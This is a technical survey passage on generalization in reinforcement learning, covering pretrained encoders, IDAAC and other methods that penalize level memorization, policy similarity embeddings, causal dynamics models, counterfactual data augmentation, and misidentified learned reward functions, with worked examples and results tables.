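An encoder trained on millions of varied photographs may already handle changes that it would otherwise have to learn through augmentation. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) used the early layers of a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This method, PIE-G, improved generalization by 55% on average in tests with difficult video backgrounds. *VIGOR* describes frozen encoders of this kind as a way to bypass augmentation.

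The benefit of a pretrained encoder depends on how the agent uses it. *VRL3* (2022) cautions that starting from an ImageNet encoder alone may give no significant advantage over training from scratch, and combines the encoder with further training on recorded and new experience. *Now You See That* describes pretrained representations as promising, but argues that generalizing beyond what visual augmentation achieves requires additional training objectives, such as DrAC's penalty on differences between policies.

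Pretraining also can't identify which features matter for a particular task. A general-purpose encoder should represent the lamp as well as the dirty dishes, so a policy built on it can still rely on the lamp. Augmentation could prevent this by switching the lamp on and off in the images, but only if the designer already knows the lamp is irrelevant.

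## Penalties that make an agent ignore which training level it is in

An agent that trains on a few hundred generated levels can learn to recognize each one by its background or layout and memorize what to do there. Several methods try to remove the information that identifies the level. Unlike image augmentation, they don't need a designer to specify which details carry that information.

### Why a critic memorizes levels

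Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the critic. Suppose two levels open with the same scene, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. Both require the same first action, but the black level takes 10 steps to finish and the blue level takes 20. With a final reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, their starting values are $10 \times 0.99^{10} = 9.04$ and $10 \times 0.99^{20} = 8.18$. If the critic ignores the background, its best prediction is 8.61 for both levels, which leaves a squared error of about 0.19. It can remove this error by learning to predict 9.04 when the background is black and 8.18 when it is blue.

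The actor doesn't need the background to choose actions, but agents that learn from images commonly share layers between the actor and the critic. The actor therefore also receives the features that identify the level and can base its actions on them.

Raileanu and Fergus describe an example from Ninja, a Procgen game where the goal is always to the right. A PPO agent needed 24 steps for one level and 50 for another, and gave the shorter level's opening image a higher value although both images showed the same situation. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly during an episode, as if they were based on the number of steps remaining, while an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. Across six training set sizes, both the test score and the critic's error rose as the number of levels increased.

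### How IDAAC hides the level from the actor

Raileanu and Fergus's method, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), gives the actor and the critic separate networks. They argue that separation alone isn't enough, because the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy, and the critic's error normally helps shape the actor's features. They therefore also train the policy network to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average.

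The advantage depends much less on the level's length than the value does. Suppose a wrong first move adds two steps in either level. Its advantage is then about −0.18 in the short level and −0.16 in the long one, a difference of 0.02, while the starting values differ by 0.86.

The last component is an adversarial loss. A discriminator receives the codes of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first one came earlier. The policy network's encoder learns to keep the discriminator uncertain by minimizing

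$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - D)$$

This loss is 0.69 when $D = 0.5$ and 1.20 when $D = 0.9$, so a code that reveals the agent's progress through the level costs more than one that doesn't. The policy network's full objective is

$$J_{\text{IDAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A - \alpha_i L_E$$

where $J_\pi$ is PPO's policy objective, $S_\pi$ rewards varied actions and $L_A$ is the squared error in predicting the advantage.

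The adversarial loss trains the encoder to hide the agent's progress through a level, but this doesn't necessarily hide which level it is in. If a level's background is always black, the color doesn't help the discriminator tell which of two observations came later, so the encoder can keep it. Like MISA's environment classifier, the loss can also penalize useful information. In a game with a key and a door, having the key shows that an observation came later, but the agent needs to know whether it has the key.

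### Results on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps. The table gives average scores over the 16 games and 10 seeds, as a percentage of PPO's score. DAAC is IDAAC without the adversarial loss.

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
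| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The adversarial loss adds only 1.4 points on test levels, well within the standard deviation of about 6, so this table gives little evidence that it helps. IDAAC's gain over PPO also varies widely between games. IDAAC raised the test score from 3.7 to 18.5 in BigFish and from 5.2 to 23.3 in Plunder, but only from 5.5 to 5.6 in Maze. In half of the games, it improved on PPO by less than a third or not at all.

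IDAAC raised the score in CoinRun from 8.6 to 9.4. Every level has the end wall, so the wall doesn't help identify the level. Penalizing an agent for encoding which level it is in therefore doesn't stop it from heading for the wall.

Two ablations tested the other components. One kept a shared network but added advantage prediction. The other separated the networks but trained the policy network to predict values instead of advantages. DAAC did better than both on most games. The comparison does not include separate networks without any extra prediction. For that case, Raileanu and Fergus rely on an earlier study, which found that such networks learned very poorly.

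IBAC-SNI combines selective noise injection with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the learned representation can retain about the observation. It hardly improved on PPO, but its settings had been tuned only on CoinRun, while most of the methods it was compared with had been tuned on Procgen.

Mixreg trains a network on mixtures of observations, with the training targets mixed in the same proportions. If it blends 70% of an image with a value of 10 and 30% of an image with a value of 5, the critic should predict 8.5. This makes it harder for the network to store an unrelated value for each level.

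### What the actor and critic each encode

Later measurements support the idea that a critic needs more information about the level than an actor does. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen with either shared or separate representations for the actor and critic. They measured the mutual information between each representation and several other quantities, which is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about them. The table shows how these measurements change when the representations are separate instead of shared.

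| What the code reveals | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's representation contained more information about the return even though it no longer shared layers with the critic. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence which actions the agent learns to take, which leads it to observations that contain more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before.

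Their results conflict with part of the case for IDAAC. PPO with separate networks and no extra prediction did better than PPO with a shared network on both training and test levels, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. The improvement wasn't just due to model size, since separate networks also beat a shared one with four times as many parameters. Separation is therefore a better-supported explanation of DAAC's gains than advantage prediction.

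Garcin and colleagues also tried other training objectives for the actor. Image augmentation improved training and test scores for all three algorithms they studied. Predicting the environment's dynamics helped only the two algorithms that train on larger and more varied batches. MICo, the metric that pairs next states at random, generally hurt. They hypothesize that the quantity the actor learns to predict matters less than whether it learns information that holds across levels.

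They also derive a limit on the gap between the average return in the training levels and in the full distribution:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

$I(Z_A; L)$ is the information that the actor's code $Z_A$ contains about the level, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is twice the largest possible size of a return. If the code contains no information about the level, the gap is zero. But even a perfect representation often has to contain some. Suppose a robot has to reject defective parts, and 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another. A code that records only "accept" or "reject" still gives some information about the level, because "reject" is more common in the second.

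A developer could also reduce this information by choosing different training levels. If both levels in the earlier example lasted 10 steps, learning their backgrounds would not help the critic. Garcin and colleagues' bound builds on their earlier work on selecting training levels.

### Grouping states by the behaviour they call for

A different approach specifies what should stay the same across levels instead of what to hide. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat two states as similar if the best actions are the same now and from then on. Their policy similarity metric replaces the reward difference in a bisimulation metric with a difference between optimal policies:

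$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

The total variation distance TV is 0 if the two policies choose the same action and 1 if they never do.

The main test is a task in which an agent moves right and has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The obstacle can stand in 26 positions and the floor can have 11 heights, which gives 286 levels. Two states from different levels are at distance 0 if the agent has to jump in three steps in both. If it has to jump in three steps in one and four in the other, the best actions differ at two later moments, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance is $0.99^3 + 0.99^4 = 1.93$. A bisimulation metric instead matches states that are equally far from the start, even though their best actions differ if the obstacles stand in different places.

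To learn policy similarity embeddings (PSEs), the training program takes a state from one level and finds the most similar state on the best route through another. It pulls the codes of this pair together and pushes the first state's code away from the codes of other states on that route. The method requires an optimal policy for each training level, or a good approximation. In the jumping task, Agarwal and colleagues computed the best routes and trained the agent to imitate them.

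They trained on 18 levels and tested on the other 268. The training levels were spread widely over the possible layouts, confined to a narrow region, or chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
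| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

PSEs did best when combined with augmentation, and on their own they did not help on the narrow set. Both the metric and the training method mattered. On the wide set, the combined method's 87.0% fell to 23.1% when Agarwal and colleagues used a bisimulation metric instead, and to 17.5% when they kept the policy metric but trained the codes to match its distances directly, as DBC does. They chose the settings on 54 unseen levels of the wide set, which may slightly favour the results in that column.

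In a variant, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random convolution hurt generalization here because it hid the colour, while PSEs still helped. Unlike augmentation, PSEs don't require the designer to know whether colour matters.

On the linear control task used to test invariant policy optimization (IPO), grouping states that the metric placed almost zero distance apart brought the cost close to that of an agent with direct access to the state. This took two training environments, with which IPO still depended on the distractors. On control tasks with unseen video backgrounds, adding PSEs to DrQ raised the score from 549 to 789 for a walking robot and from 220 to 308 for the cheetah. Here the metric came from policies already trained for 500,000 steps. When DrQ started from those same policies, PSEs still scored higher on the walking robot, 829 against 709.

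### When one fixed response is not enough

The policy similarity metric assumes that the best behaviour in the training levels is worth copying elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues challenge this with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. A hand-drawn map also shows where the otters are, and a robot that trains in a few zoos can learn to read their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. If the robot then misreads 10% of new maps, it would have done better by peeking.

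The zoo example counts against requiring a policy to be optimal in every training environment, as IPO does, because peeking is suboptimal in all of them. It is not an argument against invariance in general, since peeking is the same procedure in every zoo.

The argument rests on a model called the epistemic POMDP. Each episode takes place in a decision problem drawn at random from those still consistent with the agent's training experience, weighted by their probability given that experience, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. If the agent's initial beliefs are correct, its expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in testing. The best policy generally needs memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about which problem the agent faces. If a single policy is optimal in every remaining problem, the uncertainty doesn't matter, but a policy that is optimal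 in most of them can still do badly.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the drawback with a game in which an agent guesses the label of a clothing picture, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right. Their DQN agent repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 20 points on average if episodes end after 100 guesses. An agent that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. The best strategy for an agent without memory is to choose at random each time, guessing "shirt" with probability two-thirds and "coat" otherwise, which loses 0.8 points on average.

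LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses between them at random. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on test levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell below that of the untrained agent during training, while LEEP's did not.

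### Exploration in training and in new levels

Taking random actions is an inefficient way to explore a new maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) train a separate policy to explore in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, rewarding it for reaching images unlike those it has already seen in the episode. In Maze, with 200 training levels, this policy's score dropped by 1.7% in unseen levels, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that varied exploration is harder to memorize than a route to a reward.

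The exploration policy doesn't solve the maze by itself, and even avoids the goal because reaching it ends the episode. The algorithm, ExpGen, therefore also trains a group of policies to maximize reward. In a new level, the agent follows them when they agree on an action and otherwise explores. ExpGen solved 83% of unseen Maze levels, compared with 66% for the previous best method.

Zisselman and colleagues also show why removing visual detail can't always prevent memorization. They hid the walls and the goal, so that the image revealed almost nothing about which maze the agent was in. An agent with memory still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. They argue that such an agent can identify a familiar maze by bumping into its walls.

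Exploration during training can also help, as Weltevrede and colleagues found in their four-room grid. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ruled out any effect of representation learning by using a 5 × 5 grid and a table of values instead of a neural network. They trained the agent from one corner and tested it from another. Occasional random moves and a bonus for rarely tried actions both led to the best route in training, but only the bonus reliably led to the best route from the new corner.

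For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues use several value estimates to direct the agent to states where more experience would reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. They separate this from the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which level the agent is in, which more visits to the same state cannot remove.

### Comparison with adding more levels

Raileanu and Fergus do not test IDAAC directly against PPO with a larger set of levels, but Garcin and colleagues' bound shows how much information a penalty would have to remove to lower the bound as much as adding levels does. If returns lie between 0 and 10, so that $D = 20$, and the actor's code identifies every training level perfectly, the bound on the gap is 4.6 with 200 levels and 0.86 with 10,000. Reducing the information by 20%, the reduction measured for a separate actor, lowers the 200-level bound only to 4.1. To lower it to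 0.86, a penalty would have to remove about 97% of the information. Actual gaps can be much smaller than these upper limits.

The gains from preventing memorization should therefore shrink as levels are added. After training on 10,000 levels, PPO's critic no longer appeared to track the number of remaining steps. Similarly, the zookeeper can learn to read new maps if it trains in enough zoos. The benefit of separate networks is more likely to last, because they also improved the training scores. Augmentation and PSEs can still be useful when additional levels are hard to produce, or when the level generator never varies the feature that changes in testing.

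## Causal dynamics models and counterfactual data

Even when a level generator never varies some feature, a program can produce new combinations by taking recorded experience apart and reassembling it. To do this correctly, the program needs to account for which parts of a scene affect which others. A causal dynamics model can provide this information. Like the world models described earlier, it predicts the next state, but it predicts each variable only from that variable's causes.

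### Why dense models fail on unfamiliar values

Most learned dynamics models are dense, meaning they use the action and every current variable to predict every variable's next value. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts the angle of door A partly from the angle of door B and the time. This does little harm while both stay within the range of the training data. But if the robot works at an hour that never occurred in training, the clock can distort the predictions for door A and everything else in the room.

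A sparse causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another only if the first directly affects the second. The clock affects only its own next reading, so an unfamiliar hour can distort only the prediction of that reading. An unfamiliar angle of door B can distort only the predictions for door B and the variables it directly affects. Over several steps, errors can spread further, but only along the arrows.

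Bisimulation solves part of this problem by discarding the clock when it doesn't affect reward. But the model of the remaining variables can still be dense, so its prediction for door A may depend on door B.

### Testing each possible arrow

Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), tests whether variable $i$ affects the next value of variable $j$ by comparing two predictions. One uses the action and the whole current state, and the other leaves out variable $i$. The test measures how much worse the prediction becomes on average:

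$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

CDL draws an arrow if this quantity, the conditional mutual information, reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the full model assigns a probability of 0.8 to what door A does next. If leaving out door A's current angle lowers this to 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. If leaving out the clock makes no difference, the logarithm is 0. With a threshold of 0.02, CDL would draw an arrow from door A's current angle but not from the clock.

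CDL needs only one test per possible arrow, or 420 in total for 20 variables and an action, whereas ICP searches through subsets of variables. CDL also works with data from a single environment. These advantages require that the agent observes the full state, that variables don't affect each other within a single time step, and that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. The state must also contain no redundant information, such as a robot's joint angles together with the position of its hand. CDL can therefore miss a cause that a cue tracks perfectly, as can the earlier test for direct causes of reward.

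CDL trains one network per predicted variable, with a mask that can hide any of the inputs, because training a separate model for every pair of variables would take too much computation.

### Which variables CDL keeps

CDL derives a state abstraction from the finished graph. It keeps the variables that the agent's actions can change, directly or indirectly, such as the two doors. It also keeps anything that affects those variables, such as an obstacle that could block a door, and discards the rest, including the clock.

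Because the abstraction doesn't depend on a reward, the robot can use it to learn to open either door. An abstraction based on the reward for opening door A would discard door B. But CDL's abstraction fails when the reward depends on something it discards. On an empty road, a traffic light doesn't affect how a car moves, so CDL would discard the light even if the reward penalized driving through a red light. Wang and colleagues exclude such tasks, which they assume are relatively uncommon.

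The abstraction can also keep too much, since most tasks involve only a few of the things an agent can control. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore introduces a method that also learns the causes of the reward and derives a smaller abstraction for each task.

### Predictions inside and outside the training range

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. In the "chemical" environment, changing the colour of one of ten objects can change the colours of others. CDL correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of the possible arrows as present or absent. The other environment had a robot arm, three blocks and three moving markers that affected nothing else, and CDL's accuracy there was 90.2%.

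The second figure looks better than it is, because most of the 552 possible arrows don't exist. CDL found only 61% of those that do, with a precision of 98%, which implies that it missed about 52 real arrows and added about two false ones. It often missed the effect of the two blocks that the robot couldn't move, because collisions with them were rare in the data. A model without these arrows can't predict that such a block will stop the robot's hand. CDL still did better than a method that penalizes the number of inputs, which had an accuracy of 84.4%. Both results are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the final thresholds by comparing the graphs with the true one.

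To test the models outside the training range, they moved the markers, or the objects in the chemical environment, to unfamiliar positions and measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. All the methods performed similarly on familiar states, but on unfamiliar ones CDL stayed about as accurate, while the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments. One of the three CDL runs with the robot arm had included a false arrow from a marker, and its predictions became slightly worse.

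The researchers then used the models to plan for new tasks. CDL learned to lift and stack blocks from less experience than the other methods, and its policies outperformed theirs in unfamiliar states. These tests show that the agent can ignore irrelevant markers, but none included a cue that coincides with the goal.

CDL has no advantage when every object can affect every other. In another environment, objects on a small grid could push or block each other, so the true causal graph was dense.

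### Swapping parts of recorded transitions

Billiards has the same problem, because any ball might eventually hit any other. At most moments, however, most of the balls are not touching. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, use such moments to create new training data. Their method, CoDA, works on pairs of recorded transitions:

1. It identifies which parts of the scene are independent in each transition.
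2. It picks a part that is independent in both and copies it from one transition to the other, including its next state and any action that affects it.
3. It checks the combined scene and rejects it if the copied part would now interact with something else.

For example, the method could combine a red ball rolling left in one recording with a blue ball rolling right in another. It would reject the combination if the red ball's new position were next to the blue ball.

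With $n$ transitions and $m$ independent parts, there are up to $n^m$ combinations. A thousand transitions with two parts give up to a million, including the original thousand. The new combinations add no information about how either ball moves alone, but they let the agent practise in many more situations.

Image augmentation is a special case of this idea in which the designer asserts that appearance and physics are always independent. In CoDA, the independence can hold in only some states.

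#### Learning when parts are independent

CoDA uses a local mask, a table showing which variables affect which in a given state. To learn the mask, Pitis and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next state. At each layer, its attention weights determine how much each object's prediction draws on the others. The researchers multiply these weights across layers and treat any result below a threshold as independence.

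Suppose there are two balls and two layers, and the weight between the balls is 0.01 in each direction in both layers. The combined weight is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$, which is below the threshold of 0.05 used in one experiment. If the weights were 0.1, the combined weight would be 0.18, and CoDA would treat the balls as interacting.

Overlooking an independence only reduces the amount of new data. Wrongly assuming one is more serious because it produces transitions that could never happen, such as two balls passing through each other. In two robot tasks, the researchers used a cautious rule instead of learning a mask. The rule treated objects as independent of the gripper only if they were more than 10 cm away. It excluded many valid swaps, but CoDA still roughly halved the experience needed.

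Besides a correct mask, CoDA requires each part to follow the same rules in both recordings. Suppose a puck slides across ice in one recording and across a dry floor in another. The puck doesn't change the floor in either case, but copying its movement from the ice to the dry floor would give the wrong speed.

Masks that change with the state may fail in unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues compared CDL, which uses the same causal graph in every state, with a method that selects a single cause for each variable based on the current state. In one chemical environment, CDL's accuracy was 97.3% on both familiar and unfamiliar states, while the other method's accuracy fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unfamiliar ones.

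#### How much the extra data helps

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong where the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over 10 seeds. MBPO generates extra data with a learned simulator, and both it and CoDA doubled the size of the dataset.

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With MBPO | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
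| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the number of real transitions. In another experiment, with objects that bounced off each other, an agent that used the learned mask did better than one without CoDA, but the true mask worked best. Using the same transformer to generate whole transitions worked poorly. Judging whether two objects interact is apparently easier than predicting exactly what they will do. All of these tests used the environment that produced the data, so they measure learning speed, not generalization.

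### Generating scenes that never occurred

CoDA can't separate parts that share a cause. If a robot is holding two boxes, the next position of each depends on the robot's hand, so copying one box from another recording would also require copying the hand. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) solves this by using a learned dynamics model to predict outcomes instead of copying them. It generates a new scene in which each group of causes resembles something in the recordings, even if the whole scene does not. The model, constrained by the local mask, then predicts what happens next.

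In the main test, a robot with a hook had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. The recordings only showed it sweeping one box aside and leaving the other in the middle. The results table gives success rates in percent for two algorithms that learn from recordings, averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
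| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, with a dense model | 15.3 | 26.0 |

Rebalancing matters because rare positions become rarer in combination. If each box is at the side in a tenth of the data and the generator combines their positions independently, both are there in only a hundredth of the new scenes. The researchers knew that the task involved placing both boxes, so they spread the generated box positions more evenly. They also assumed that the mask was known. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a task it has never seen completed, but it needed considerable help from the designer.

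The dense model's poor result agrees with a simpler navigation test, where its error was lower than the sparse model's on the original data (0.14 against 0.23) but higher on the generated data (0.95 against 0.33). A developer who compared the models only on recordings like those used in training would have wrongly chosen the dense model.

### Changing a hidden common cause

Two variables can also be correlated because something unobserved affects both. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a car that trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both follow the daily cycle of sunlight and human activity, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. A policy that learns to expect empty roads in the dark could fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

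Conventional robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for the worst case within a small range around each familiar state. Making a familiar road slightly brighter or busier does not produce a busy night, and a range wide enough to include busy nights would also include many impossible scenes. Ding and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best worst-case return when the distribution of the hidden cause changes. They prove that in some decision problems, if this distribution changes enough, the conventional approach earns less than their policy by at least an eighth of the highest possible return, whatever range it uses.

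Since the hidden cause is unobserved, their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect of changing it. It picks one variable in a recorded state and replaces its value with the value from another state. It chooses the state $k$ with the highest ratio

$$\frac{(s^i_t - s^i_k)^2}{\lVert s^{\neg i}_t - s^{\neg i}_k \rVert^2}$$

so the chosen variable should differ greatly while everything else stays similar. For example, suppose the current state has a brightness of 1 and a traffic level of 0.9. A state with values 0 and 0.5 has a ratio of $1/0.16 = 6.25$, and one with values 0.8 and 0.8 has a ratio of $0.04/0.01 = 4$. The algorithm picks the first and sets the brightness to 0, which creates a busy night. A learned model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the next state and the reward, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

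The researchers built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which the correlation between two variables changed from training to testing. In four tasks ("distraction"), one of the variables was irrelevant and could distract the agent. In the other four ("composition"), both variables mattered but appeared in new combinations. The scores below are from the changed environments, scaled so that SAC's score in the original environment is 1. The middle column gives the best result among six other methods, including DBC and MoCoDA.

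| Task | Correlation | SAC | Best other method | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Distraction | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Distraction | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Distraction | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Composition | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Composition | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Composition | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
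| Door | Composition | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC also kept at least 92% of SAC's score in the original environments. Penalizing large weights in SAC's own networks helped with distractions but not with new combinations, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gains. RSC-SAC's score on the Behavior task fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the altered states and to 0.51 without the causal graph.

The comparison with MoCoDA is less informative because MoCoDA, which Ding and colleagues gave an approximate graph, performed poorly even before the correlations changed, scoring only 0.41 to 0.79 in the original environments. Their own method has a related weakness, because replacing one variable at a time can break real causal relations. When more than 80% of the training data was altered, performance dropped sharply in both the original and the changed environments.

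### Getting objects and interactions from images

All of these methods start from a list of meaningful variables, such as the position of each block, but an image doesn't provide such a list. Neighbouring pixels change together when an object moves, which violates CDL's assumption that each variable changes independently given the current state and action.

Recent work tries to learn the objects first. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025) divide each observation into codes for separate objects and train a transformer to predict how the objects move and interact. They report faster learning and better final performance than earlier agents on tasks with many objects. *Causal Process Models* (2025) also extracts objects from images, but uses reinforcement learning to build the causal graph as the scene unfolds. *Causal-JEPA*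 (2026) trains a world model by masking the codes of objects.

Even with the right objects, an agent needs data in which they interact. Wang and colleagues rewarded their data-collecting agent for finding transitions that a dense model predicted better than the causal model, since these suggest that the causal graph is missing an arrow. This raised the graph's accuracy only slightly, from 89.1% with random skills to 90.2%. An agent rewarded for any prediction error did no better than random, because it kept moving the same block around instead of testing what else could affect its hand.

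### Where the reward for a new scene comes from

Swapping parts of recordings can separate a goal from a cue that always accompanied it. Suppose each episode in the kitchen lasts one step, and the lamp is on exactly when the dishes are dirty. If neither affects the other, a program given this fact can combine clean dishes from one recording with a lit lamp from another. It could also put the coin from a short CoinRun level into a longer one, so that the coin is no longer at the end.

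But the recordings contain no reward for washing clean dishes under a lit lamp. In the experiment with bouncing objects, Pitis and colleagues used the environment's true reward function, which in the dishes example would correctly give 0. MoCoDA likewise labels its generated data with the reward of the intended task. Copying the reward from one of the original recordings would require knowing whether that reward came from the dishes or the lamp.

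In Pong, Pitis and colleagues trained a classifier on the recordings to predict the reward, and Ding and colleagues also use a learned model. In the kitchen, a model that rewards washing when the lamp is on fits the recordings as well as one that rewards washing dirty dishes. Choosing the model with fewer inputs doesn't help, since each needs only one besides the action. If training produces the lamp model, that model will assign a reward of 1 to washing clean dishes whenever the lamp is on, and an agent trained on the swapped data will learn to wash whenever the lamp is on. Counterfactual examples for training a reward model also need a source of correct labels.

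## Learned reward functions that depend on the wrong features

Developers who can't write down a reward function for a task can train a model to predict the reward, usually from people's preferences or demonstrations. This reward model can depend on a cue just as a policy can, and an agent that learns perfectly from it will pursue the cue. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls a learned reward misidentified if it predicts new preferences accurately but leads to poor behaviour when an agent maximizes it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion that arises while learning a reward. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

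### Learning from comparisons and demonstrations

To learn from preferences, developers show people pairs of recorded trajectories and ask which one is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$:

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)}}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. If the sums are 3 and 1, a person should choose the higher-reward trajectory with probability 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

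Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to find a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Many functions would, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice by assuming that the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(r(\tau))$, so trajectories with higher reward are more common but others still occur. Training raises the reward for features that appear more often in the demonstrations than they would under the current reward. Unlike imitation without a reward function, IRL yields a reward that can be used to train a new policy in another environment.

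Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on recordings like those it was trained on, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest score. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour with the highest score is then overrated by about 3.2 on average. Errors can be much larger if the model relies on the wrong feature, because a policy can push that feature far beyond its range in the recordings.

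### Accurate preferences and poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and used the true reward to label pairs of the resulting trajectories. The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for reward models trained on 52,326 pairs.

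| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 by that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. By the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The other two tasks showed the same reversal, so a failure of reinforcement learning does not explain these results.

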